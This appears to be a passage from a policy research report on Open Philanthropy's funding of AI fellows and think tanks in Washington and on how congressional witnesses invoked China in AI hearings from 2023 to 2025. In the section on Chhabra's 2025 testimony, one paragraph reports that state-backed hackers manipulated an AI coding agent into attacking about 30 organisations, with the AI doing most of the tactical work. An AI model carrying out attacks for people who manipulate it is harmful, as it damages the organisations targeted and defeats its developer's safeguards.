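| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | To support Horizon, through Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | To study potential risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | To study biosecurity |
| RAND | 2024 | $2.5 million | To train people in technology policy and pay for research |

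CSET received about three times as much as Horizon and RAND combined, and its money came before Horizon existed. Politico put Open Philanthropy's funding for CSET at $97 million, but the foundation's individual grants add up to about $5 million more. The 2020 grant to CNAS funded the work of one researcher, Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy let Jason Matheny decide how to use its 2024 gift to RAND, and he also controlled the two 2023 grants.

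In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz said RAND's grants for 2023 totaled $16 million and were all for work on AI risk. Politico's figures add up to $15.5 million, most of it for biosecurity, so the two totals may cover different grants.

The Washington Examiner reports that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money from wealthy people in technology, has also given Horizon millions of dollars. In 2023 Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had spent on the fellows beyond the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

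Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship's first 15 fellows in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. None of the 15 descriptions mentions China or export controls. One fellow went to the Center for Democracy and Technology to work on fairness in the government's use of technology, a concern of critics who think safety advocates neglect present harms. Another had been an engineer at Nvidia.

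By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow working for him. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on the three of them for AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments, the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

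By early 2026 the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows and was training 35 more. The Examiner counted nine fellows in the offices of congressional Republicans and six in those of Democrats. These 15 are less than a fifth of Horizon's total, though the count may leave out committee staff. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken fellows. Horizon lists among its past hosts the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which deals with competition from China.

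### RAND and the rules on AI safety

The best-documented influence of Open Philanthropy's grantees is on President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required the government's standards institute, NIST, to develop ways of testing whether AI is safe. It also required companies developing very powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses to report on their training and safety tests. The legal basis for this reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order did not let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

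Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told a RAND meeting that its analyses had informed a "key executive action" he expected from the White House the following week. In December 2023 a second Politico article reported that a senior RAND information scientist and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. Cruz repeated this in his letter and paraphrased RAND's reply that it had only made initial recommendations for some provisions.

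Cruz is a hostile source who presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, but RAND does not deny that it helped, and the dispute is about how much. Cruz also argued that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND information scientist who had worked in the Biden White House with Matheny, made to a Senate panel on 19 September. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alstott may already have been suggesting the same ideas to the White House by then. It also doesn't show whether he persuaded officials or they already agreed with him.

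RAND staff also tried to persuade Congress to license the most advanced AI. On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The proposal aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked people to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because it was unfinished. Matheny himself later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

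Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley then put licensing into a legislative framework. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether its Horizon fellow had worked on the plan. The fellow may have, but others, including Sam Altman, had also urged Congress to license advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". His opposition counts against some critics' suspicion that Open Philanthropy's network wanted licensing to protect companies like Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. Congress has not passed a licensing law.

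### Fellows and analysts on China

Matheny claimed at the same RAND meeting that the organisation's work had "informed new export controls", probably meaning the changes that the Biden administration announced that month. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed a Reuters report on 17 October that Washington was about to restrict chips that fell just below the 2022 limits and require companies to report shipments of the chips they could still sell.

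Matheny's remark is good evidence that RAND supplied analysis to officials, since he was speaking to his own staff and had held a senior White House post until June 2022. But it is poor evidence that the rule would have been different without RAND, because a chief executive has reason to overstate the importance of his employees' work when speaking to them, and officials could see for themselves that Nvidia had designed the A800 to fit under the old limits. RAND has not publicly said which analysis he meant.

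Two Horizon fellows worked directly on export controls, according to profiles Horizon published. One supported the controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, where he studied whether controls could reduce the dangers of combining AI with biology. Both received offers to stay in government. The data scientist's project is a rare example of a fellow using a China policy to address a catastrophic risk. Neither profile shows that the fellow changed a rule or a bill. Republicans in Congress had been asking for tighter controls since October 2022.

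A Senate Commerce Committee aide told Politico that a third fellow had worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research, and that the committee had then hired the fellow full-time. This is one of the few cases in which the host confirmed both what the fellow worked on and the permanent job.

The evidence of a fellow's influence is much weaker in the case of Senator Banks. The Examiner reported that while a Horizon fellow worked in his office, his staff and Senator Elizabeth Warren's drafted letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. He then introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office's silence about any part the fellow played in the bill is not evidence either way, since congressional offices often ignore such questions.

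Fellows who worked on China did not necessarily bring a safety advocate's views to the subject. A spokesperson for the House Science Committee told Politico that its fellow worked under the direction of policy staff on the committee's priorities, which included "promoting innovation and American competitiveness". A fellow at the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party would spend the year on competition with China, even if the donor cared mainly about loss of control. Horizon's strongest defence against the charge that it steers Congress is that hosts direct the fellows. If that is right, donors who hoped that fellows would make Congress more cautious had no way to ensure it.

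### Telling influence from agreement

Separating what people did from whether it changed the outcome makes the cases easier to compare. The table ranks the cases by how strong the evidence is that policy changed.

| Case | Subject | Evidence of involvement | Evidence that it changed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's drafts for the 2023 executive order | Safety rules | Strong: RAND accepts that it made recommendations | Moderate |
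| RAND's analysis for the 2023 chip controls | China | Moderate: Matheny's own remark | Weak |
| Fellows at the Commerce Department and House Foreign Affairs Committee | China, partly safety | Strong: Horizon's profiles | Weak |
| Senate Commerce Committee fellow | Chip industry | Strong: the committee's account | None published |
| Licensing proposals | Safety rules | Strong for Alstott, weak for Blumenthal's fellow | A framework, but no law |
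| GAIN AI Act | China | Weak: a fellow worked in the office | None published |

The strongest case of influence by funded fellows and think tanks concerns the safety rules in Biden's executive order on AI, not China policy. The order was easy to undo because a president can revoke one with a signature, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. He kept the main controls on chip exports to China at first and loosened them later.

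Horizon takes no policy positions, and says it does not send fellows to particular offices and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. RAND told Politico that it has "strict guidelines" to stop funders from influencing its analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's grants did not affect its recommendations about long-term AI dangers. CSET says it chooses its own research projects and recommendations.

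These replies address whether donors give orders, but a donor who chooses people well does not need to give any. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". But it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot says that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and some fellows have criticised the apocalyptic arguments in print. A programme meant only to spread those arguments would be unlikely to choose such fellows.

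Fellows may still have goals of their own. Schneider introduced a conversation with Zwetsloot in *Doing Big Things in Policy* by saying that successful policymakers focus on outcomes and work backwards from the impact they want. This is ordinary career advice, but a fellow who follows it will try to do more than carry out the host's instructions.

The main difficulty in judging fellows' influence is that offices and fellows choose each other. A senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want a fellow who knows about it. Heinrich's first fellow arrived in 2022 to support the Senate AI Caucus, which already existed, so his later interest in AI legislation cannot simply be attributed to the fellow. The same problem applies to Banks and chip controls.

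Dated drafts would be better evidence. If RAND or the White House published the texts that RAND sent in 2023, readers could see which requirements in Section 4 came from RAND and which ones officials had already written. The evidence would be stronger still if RAND had proposed something nobody else was asking for, or if officials had dropped a position after reading its analysis.

Horizon may hold the records for a fairer test of its fellows' influence. Most fellows receive several offers, so every class leaves some offices that wanted a fellow and did not get one. Those offices were presumably just as interested in AI at the start. If the offices that got fellows later backed more safety rules or tighter chip controls than the ones that were turned down, that would be evidence of influence. But with only about 15 placements in members' offices by late 2025, the difference would have to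 be large for anyone to be confident it was not due to chance.

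## What safety witnesses told Congress about China, 2023–2025

Fellows and think-tank analysts do most of their work in private, but congressional witnesses speak on the record, so their testimony better shows how safety advocates used China in their arguments to lawmakers. In 2023 the witnesses mostly asked for rules on American companies. Some cited foreign rivals to support those rules, and others played the rivalry down. By 2025 Sam Altman was warning against rules that would slow American companies, and Anthropic was asking mainly for limits on what China could buy.

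### Witnesses who wanted licences

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he suggested that the government combine licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability. He also said that people had to develop powerful AI with democratic values in mind, and that "U.S. leadership is critical" for this reason. He presented that leadership as something a licensing system could protect. His opening statement did not mention China, although he had reportedly been warning intelligence officials in private about a Chinese AGI programme since 2017.

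Two senators did mention China at that hearing. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, noted that China and other adversaries were developing AI too. But he focused on whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and did not say that the United States should hurry. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese models would promote a pro-China "point of view", according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023). He wanted AI to strengthen open markets and open societies.

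Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the industry, testified beside Altman and wanted more international cooperation. He said the world might eventually need a neutral, global organisation for AI safety, like the CERN physics laboratory.

Jason Matheny of RAND recommended licensing to the House Science Committee the following month. Hendrix (2023) dates that hearing to 22 July in *Transcript*, but he published the transcript on 25 June, so the hearing almost certainly took place on 22 June. Matheny and Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET, were the two witnesses whose organisations had received Open Philanthropy money.

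Jeff Alstott, Matheny's colleague, made six recommendations to a Senate panel on 19 September 2023. The main safety rules in President Biden's later executive order did not depend on beating China.

### The July 2023 hearing

The fullest discussion of China came on 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to the same Judiciary subcommittee. Bengio helped develop modern neural networks, and Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley who studies how people can keep control of AI. All three wanted binding rules, but they discussed foreign rivals very differently.

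Amodei raised the subject himself, although he spoke of "adversaries" and did not name China. He made three requests, which the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript sets out:

- The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the models stored on companies' servers.
- New models should have to pass safety tests, some of them by outside experts, before companies release them.
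- The government should pay for research into testing, because nobody could yet detect all the harmful things a model might do.

Amodei then explained how the requests fitted together. He said sensible supply chain policy would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies" while keeping its lead. He made this safety argument for a lead as a buffer to Congress 15 months before his first essay on the entente strategy, although his essays added it late.

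Amodei argued for mandatory tests mainly because AI might help people make biological weapons, a security argument that did not depend on a race with a rival state. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk. He told the senators that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale attacks, which he called a grave threat to national security.

Amodei argued in his written statement that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes this statement and concludes that describing AI this way encourages acceleration rather than regulation. That oversimplifies Amodei's position, since he asked in the same testimony for tests that could stop a company from releasing a model. The article is more persuasive about the likely effect on a listener. A test also takes time, so a senator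 who accepts that adversaries gain from a pause may easily conclude that they gain from a test as well.

Bengio thought the race itself was a danger. He wanted licences, independent audits and limits on systems that pose unacceptable risks. He also proposed that several secure laboratories research defences against rogue AI, under multilateral oversight "to mitigate an AI arms race". When the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked who America's competitors were, Bengio talked about its allies and suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

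Neither group includes China, so Bengio's partners would have been largely the same countries as those in Amodei's entente. But Bengio did not want any one country to lead. He warned that a democracy with superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, and that other countries needed to work on the problem in case that happened.

In answer to Blumenthal, Russell said he had been in China a month earlier, talking to the main institutions working on AGI, and thought Americans had "slightly overstated the level of threat". He said most Chinese developers were building copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals. He ranked Britain as the closest competitor because of its universities and DeepMind, although Google owns DeepMind.

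Russell thought China clearly intended to lead the world in AI. He had sat on a panel at an event honouring China's top 50 AI start-ups, and estimated that state security was the main customer for about 40 of them. These companies were very good at recognising faces, voices and the way people walk. This supports Anthropic's fear of automated repression but offers little evidence about a race to AGI.

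Russell gave senators two reasons not to let competition with China decide whether to regulate AI. One was that Chinese models were far behind, but Chinese laboratories have since come much closer. The other was that safety and innovation do not really conflict, since a system that harms people is "simply not good AI". That argument does not depend on China being behind, although a company facing a long safety test might disagree with it. He asked for licensing, a national agency, a way to switch off systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and mandatory recalls of systems that violate the rules.

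Some industry witnesses were already citing American leadership to argue for fewer rules. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified to the subcommittee on 12 September 2023 that Congress should weigh national security and misuse against preserving the American lead. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the technology industry's leading trade group warned at another Senate hearing that year that too much regulation would help authoritarian nations.

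Helen Toner of CSET testified on 17 September 2024 at a hearing on the views of industry insiders. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the race a misleading metaphor. The other witnesses included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee (Hendrix, 2024). The hearing was the last of six that the subcommittee held under the title "Oversight of AI".

### The hearings of 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time to testify before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Cruz had already made China the subject when he announced the hearing, saying that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

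Lima-Strong (2025) writes in *Transcript* that Altman and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the computing company CoreWeave urged a hands-off approach, a notable shift for some of them, including Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman did not want ill-considered rules to slow American AI efforts, and that most of the lawmakers were friendly and deferential. Altman still supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". He had proposed licensing in 2023 to manage dangerous models, but now he judged rules partly by how much delay they would cause.

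Altman may have changed his mind or adjusted to a different audience. He was speaking to a Republican-led committee three months after DeepSeek's success, and OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state AI laws. He had also told Fox Business in December 2024 that the United States had to lead because its adversaries would use the technology.

Anthropic's testimony also began to focus more on China, but in a different way. Its co-founder Jack Clark testified that year before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

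On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on East Asia. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) said the one thing senators should remember was that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor Washington could control. He criticised the Biden administration for not acting quickly or decisively enough, though he had helped design its chip controls.

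Chhabra described three kinds of competition: building the most powerful models, persuading other countries to use American AI, and adopting AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. He thought China had plenty of energy and talent and lagged seriously only in chips. By his account, the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

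He also argued that China could make better use of powerful AI, because its manufacturing and defence industries were more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity was more than 200 times as large. If he is right, the United States could lose ground even with equally good models. That is a reason to want a lead, but also a reason to use the lead to build factories and weapons rather than to proceed more cautiously. In two of his three kinds of competition, a country gains by using AI sooner.

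Chhabra made four recommendations:

- keep strict limits on chips for China, including Nvidia's H200
- tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, together with allies
- stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips and leading American models remotely
- work with allies on voluntary standards for "trusted AI"

Only the last recommendation dealt with making models safe. Chhabra said that leading Chinese laboratories, unlike most major American ones, did not usually publish their tests for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend. As a start, he said, the standards could urge developers to test models before release and to publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. He expected allied countries to prefer transparent American AI as a result.

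This testimony used China to support a safeguard, but the safeguard was weak. The standards would have required little of most leading American developers, which by Chhabra's own description already published such information. Amodei had told senators in July 2023 that companies should be required to pass tests before releasing a new model. The audience explains part of the difference, since a subcommittee on East Asia does not regulate American software. Anthropic was also supporting state transparency laws at the time, and Amodei called for binding tests again in June 2026.

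Chhabra's most alarming example supports the case for safeguards better than the case for staying ahead of China. In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers working for the Chinese state had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. The hackers were using an American model, so America's lead over China did not protect the targets, though better safeguards on the model might have. Chhabra instead concluded that American and allied defenders needed the best AI.

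### How the use of China changed

The table compares six appearances by five witnesses.

| Witness and hearing | What he said about rivals | Who raised it | Main request | What the argument supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May 2023 | US leadership is critical to AI with democratic values | Altman raised leadership; senators named China | Licensing and testing of powerful models | Safeguards, loosely |
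| Amodei, same subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | A secure supply chain gives America room for strict standards | Amodei raised "adversaries"; Hawley named China | Mandatory tests before release | Safeguards, but also opposition to a pause |
| Bengio, same hearing | An arms race is itself a danger | Bengio raised the arms race; Blumenthal asked about competitors | Licences, audits and multilateral research | Safeguards through cooperation |
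| Russell, same hearing | The Chinese threat is slightly overstated | Blumenthal asked | Licensing, a national agency and recalls | Neither; he rested the case for rules on safety |
| Altman, Senate Commerce Committee, 8 May 2025 | America's AI efforts must not slow down | The committee, in the hearing's title | Light regulation | Speed |
| Chhabra, Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, 2 December 2025 | The Communist Party wants to dominate key technologies | The hearing's subject | Tighter controls on chips, tools and remote access | Restrictions on China, with voluntary testing |

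In 2023, all four witnesses in the table wanted binding rules, whatever their views on China. Bengio and Russell most clearly resisted framing AI as a race with China. Only Amodei developed an argument that competing with rivals could make rules easier to adopt. Altman supported both American leadership and licensing but did not develop a link between them. Neither 2025 witness asked for binding safety rules on American models at these hearings.

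Committees choose their subjects and witnesses, so some of this change came from the committees rather than the witnesses. Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and gave the hearings titles about rules, while Republicans controlled it in 2025. Altman is the only witness who testified in both years, so his testimony is the best evidence that a witness's own argument changed. Anthropic's change is harder to judge because the company sent its chief executive to talk about regulation and a national security specialist to talk about China.

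The direction still fits Habryka's guess that people in Washington who took powerful AI seriously but saw no need to beat China got a poor reception. Bengio's answer about allies and Russell's doubts about the Chinese threat would have been awkward at a hearing on winning the race.

### A study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings

The most detailed study of what witnesses and senators said in these debates is Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, published in March 2026. Leach analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony. The hearings covered rules, principles, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. She listed the witnesses' affiliations, then sorted passages of one to six lines into themes to find the shared ideas about AI that made some policies seem natural and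 others unthinkable.

Leach found three such ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. She calls the last one "AI nationalism". In her view, industry witnesses linked American values to innovation with few restrictions, and senators adopted the idea, which made criticism harder.

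Dally's remarks about the American lead and Altman's emphasis on American leadership support this finding, but it describes the safety witnesses in the table poorly. Leach does not quote Amodei, Bengio, Russell or Toner as examples of AI nationalism, though all four testified at the hearings she studied. She cites Russell when discussing AI's benefits, for his estimate that AGI could be worth $14 quadrillion.

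Her category also combines different arguments. Only two of the seven people she quotes for it mention China. Coons discusses the values of Chinese AI, while Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned Congress against copying China's state-driven regulation. Gupta's warning is almost the opposite of saying that China will win because it regulates less. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for narrow rules that would not hinder innovation, and did not mention any other country in the quoted passage.

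Leach quotes Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" as a sign of the same idea, but the transcript shows that she wanted Congress to put in guardrails so that the United States would not simply defer to other countries' rules. Altman's plea that new laws should not stop small companies also reads differently given his proposal at the same hearing to license only models above a threshold.

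The study cannot show how common each idea was, because Leach gives representative quotations and does not count them. She says in one passage that industry representatives were ten of 16 participants, but her list has 21 participants. She labels eight of them purely as technology industry and three more as partly so. Those 11 are just over half, well short of the overwhelming majority she describes.

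Leach is more convincing about inevitability. In July 2023 Blumenthal dismissed a pause because he thought it would not happen, citing a domestic "gold rush" in which everyone was chasing the same prize. That argument did not depend on China. By May 2025 the race with China had become a common reason for not slowing down, so AI nationalism probably describes the Commerce Committee's hearing better than it describes most of the hearings Leach studied.

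### Whether senators answered with safeguards

Hawley responded most strongly to the China argument in 2023, and he took it in a direction Amodei had not intended by asking whether the United States should restrict or ban components made in China. Amodei said he knew little about that and was more worried about American products reaching the wrong places. Hawley then asked what would happen to AI if China successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei replied that a very large share of chips passed through the island, and Russell said he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's factories in an invasion.

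Amodei added that new American chip factories would take five to seven years to build, while the most frightening uses of AI might be two or three years away. Hawley concluded that the United States should separate its supply chain from China's wherever it could. Amodei had presented the supply chain as a way to make room for testing models, but this exchange did not cover testing, and Hawley discussed the supply chain as an industrial and military problem.

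Hawley nevertheless supported strict rules for AI companies, and had just introduced a bill with Blumenthal to let people sue over harm from AI. He named workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities and said he had no interest in corporate profits, but most of his arguments were about powerful companies. He was hawkish on China and wanted regulation, without making one depend on the other.

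Blumenthal asked about China partly with cooperation in mind, wanting to know which hostile countries the United States might need to bring into an international body. He had already noted that China seemed to agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Other senators cited foreign countries as a reason to regulate. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the United States was behind the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand because its rules protecting people's privacy online were weaker.

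Chuck Schumer came closest to using China itself in this way. When he launched his plan for AI legislation in June 2023, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules for AI. But he also called innovation the plan's "north star", so his warning could support either regulating AI or developing it faster.

Support for safeguards followed the 2023 testimony. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework, which included licensing. Blumenthal said at a hearing that month, according to his office, that regulation was certain and that the only questions were "how soon and what". But the China argument is unlikely to have persuaded him, because he had already called for licensing, outside testing and a new regulator before any witness spoke in July. In May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham,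 Peter Welch and Cory Booker had all supported a federal AI agency. The reasons senators gave most often were deepfakes in elections, lost jobs, dangerous weapons and Congress's failure to regulate social media.

In 2025 the argument more clearly affected what senators wanted, and it did not help safeguards. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about much of AI policy, but both told the May hearing that America had to beat China. A witness could no longer gain support for testing just by mentioning the rivalry, because Cruz had already used it to argue against regulation.

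The Trump administration soon allowed the H200 sales Chhabra had opposed. In January 2026 the House passed a bill against renting restricted chips abroad, which matched part of his third recommendation, though similar proposals were circulating in Congress before he testified. The bill would not require anyone to test a model.

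## The press and congressional backlash against the funded network

Politico reported on 13 October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Other outlets took up the story that month, agreeing on who had paid whom but drawing different conclusions about what the money was for. Fortune (2023) wrote that the foundation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) presented the fellows as a way for Silicon Valley to get the policies it wanted. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described Open Philanthropy as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation.

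### Present harms, big companies and hidden interests

Researchers who study bias and privacy complained that talk of extinction was pushing their subjects aside. Deborah Raji of Berkeley told Politico that such talk would steer lawmakers away from the ways AI already discriminates, spreads misinformation and weakens privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried about timing, saying Congress pays so little attention to technology that people sensed they would "get one shot". In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from that December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wondered why so few of the groups that lobbied him about existential threats asked him to regulate facial recognition.

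There is little evidence that extinction talk crowded out the other subjects. Two of the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 were about journalism and election deepfakes, and Congress never passed the licensing law that Raji feared. The critics' stronger argument was that warnings of catastrophe went beyond the evidence. Raji pointed to a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy suggesting that chatbots could help people make bioweapons, and said that anyone could find the same information on Google. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be scarce, and that people had called his foundation's pandemic work speculative before COVID.

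The same researchers thought licensing would protect the leading AI companies, because few others could afford to comply. They could point to the network's close personal ties to Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Jason Matheny had joined the trust that oversees Anthropic in September 2023. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources and leave start-ups alone. That is true of start-ups that stay small, but one that tried to catch up would face the same rules with less money.

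Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares back into philanthropy, which answers the charge of greed. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, had a different explanation for the movement's tolerance of big companies. He told Politico that many of its members think a few closely watched developers are safer than many. If he is right, they may accept a concentrated industry for safety reasons, and those companies' shareholders would still benefit.

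Ethics watchdogs objected to the arrangement regardless of what the fellows believed. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders have policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure and asked readers of Politico to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paying for foreign policy experts through an outwardly independent foundation. Levine and Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that other organisations also fund fellows. That shows the practice is common, but Stretton's rule would restrict those organisations too.

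Some of the unease came from inside the network. In Schreckinger (2023), *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described a recording of a RAND meeting at which employees raised concerns about the think tank's AI work. He said Open Philanthropy's money was so hard to refuse that people who doubted the focus on extinction would not say so on the record. Several of his sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing funding, which fits his account but makes their claims hard to check. A commenter on the EA Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* thought the movement should discuss its strategy of working inside AI companies, and cited Holly Elmore's complaint that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause for fear of losing influence.

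### The House letter to NIST

Six members of the House Science Committee responded within two months, writing on 14 December 2023 to Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023), the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the effort.

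In *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico report, Lucas's spokesperson said NIST staff had told committee staff on 2 November that the agency meant to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without competition or public notice. NIST staff then did not mention the plan at a public listening session or in a briefing for congressional staff. The six members asked how NIST would fund and oversee the work, and wanted it to hold the recipients to the same scientific standards as other federal grantees. They complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and give no evidence for their claims.

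The members did not name the two groups. Two people who knew of the plans told Politico that one was RAND, and the letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. One of these sources, who worked at a large technology company, said the committee disliked RAND's growing interest in extinction and its link to Open Philanthropy. In the letter, the members wrote only about procedure and the quality of the science.

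NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". It told Wired that it would answer the committee "through the appropriate channels", but it does not appear to have published a reply. On 19 December it asked the public for advice on how to test AI models, though it is unclear whether the committee's letter prompted this.

The letter did little harm to the institute. In January 2024 four senators asked for an extra $10 million to set it up, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Three of them (Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young) had hosted Horizon fellows, so a critic could discount their support. But in February six House members made the same request, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). They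 included Lofgren, Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who had all signed the December letter. Both groups argued that the money would help the United States lead in setting AI standards, so this time an appeal to American leadership worked in favour of a safety body.

### Cruz's letters

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected to the safety rules themselves. On 13 September 2024 he wrote to Matheny and gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in President Biden's executive order on AI. He asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it and a list of federal grants concerning AI or misinformation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) also lists requests about RAND's meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and for every document it had given the government since January 2021. RAND does not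 appear to have published an answer.

Cruz argued that RAND had ties to companies that stood to gain from the order, which is close to Raji's complaint about incumbents. He also thought the order would let the government control speech. As evidence, his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, cited RAND's advice that the government track false information in virtual worlds and its federal contracts to study misinformation. These facts show that RAND worked on misinformation, but not that it designed the AI rules to censor anyone. The order's reporting requirement covered how companies train and test powerful models. Cruz also called NIST's safety standards "woke", in effect accusing the network of caring too much about bias. Raji had made the opposite criticism a year earlier.

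Cruz criticized Matheny over the executive order but did not mention chip controls, for which Matheny had also claimed some credit. If it was wrong for a think tank with Open Philanthropy's money to help write policy, it was wrong in both cases. Cruz therefore seems to have objected more to RAND's recommendations than to its funding.

On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to disclose it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He said that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain, that its American branch was only a "virtual office", and that its staff had lobbied in Washington and were about to host a San Francisco conference with the British government's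 AI Safety Institute. His reasoning would seem to apply to almost any foreign think tank whose staff talk to Congress.

This time Cruz did bring up China, saying that tying American AI policy to European ideas would put the United States behind China in the race to lead AI innovation. He asked the department for any registration records and its communications with GovAI by 12 December. According to FedScoop, he made the letter public only ten days before that deadline. There is no public sign that the Justice Department acted on the letter, and Garland left office in January.

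### The left's complaint about chip controls

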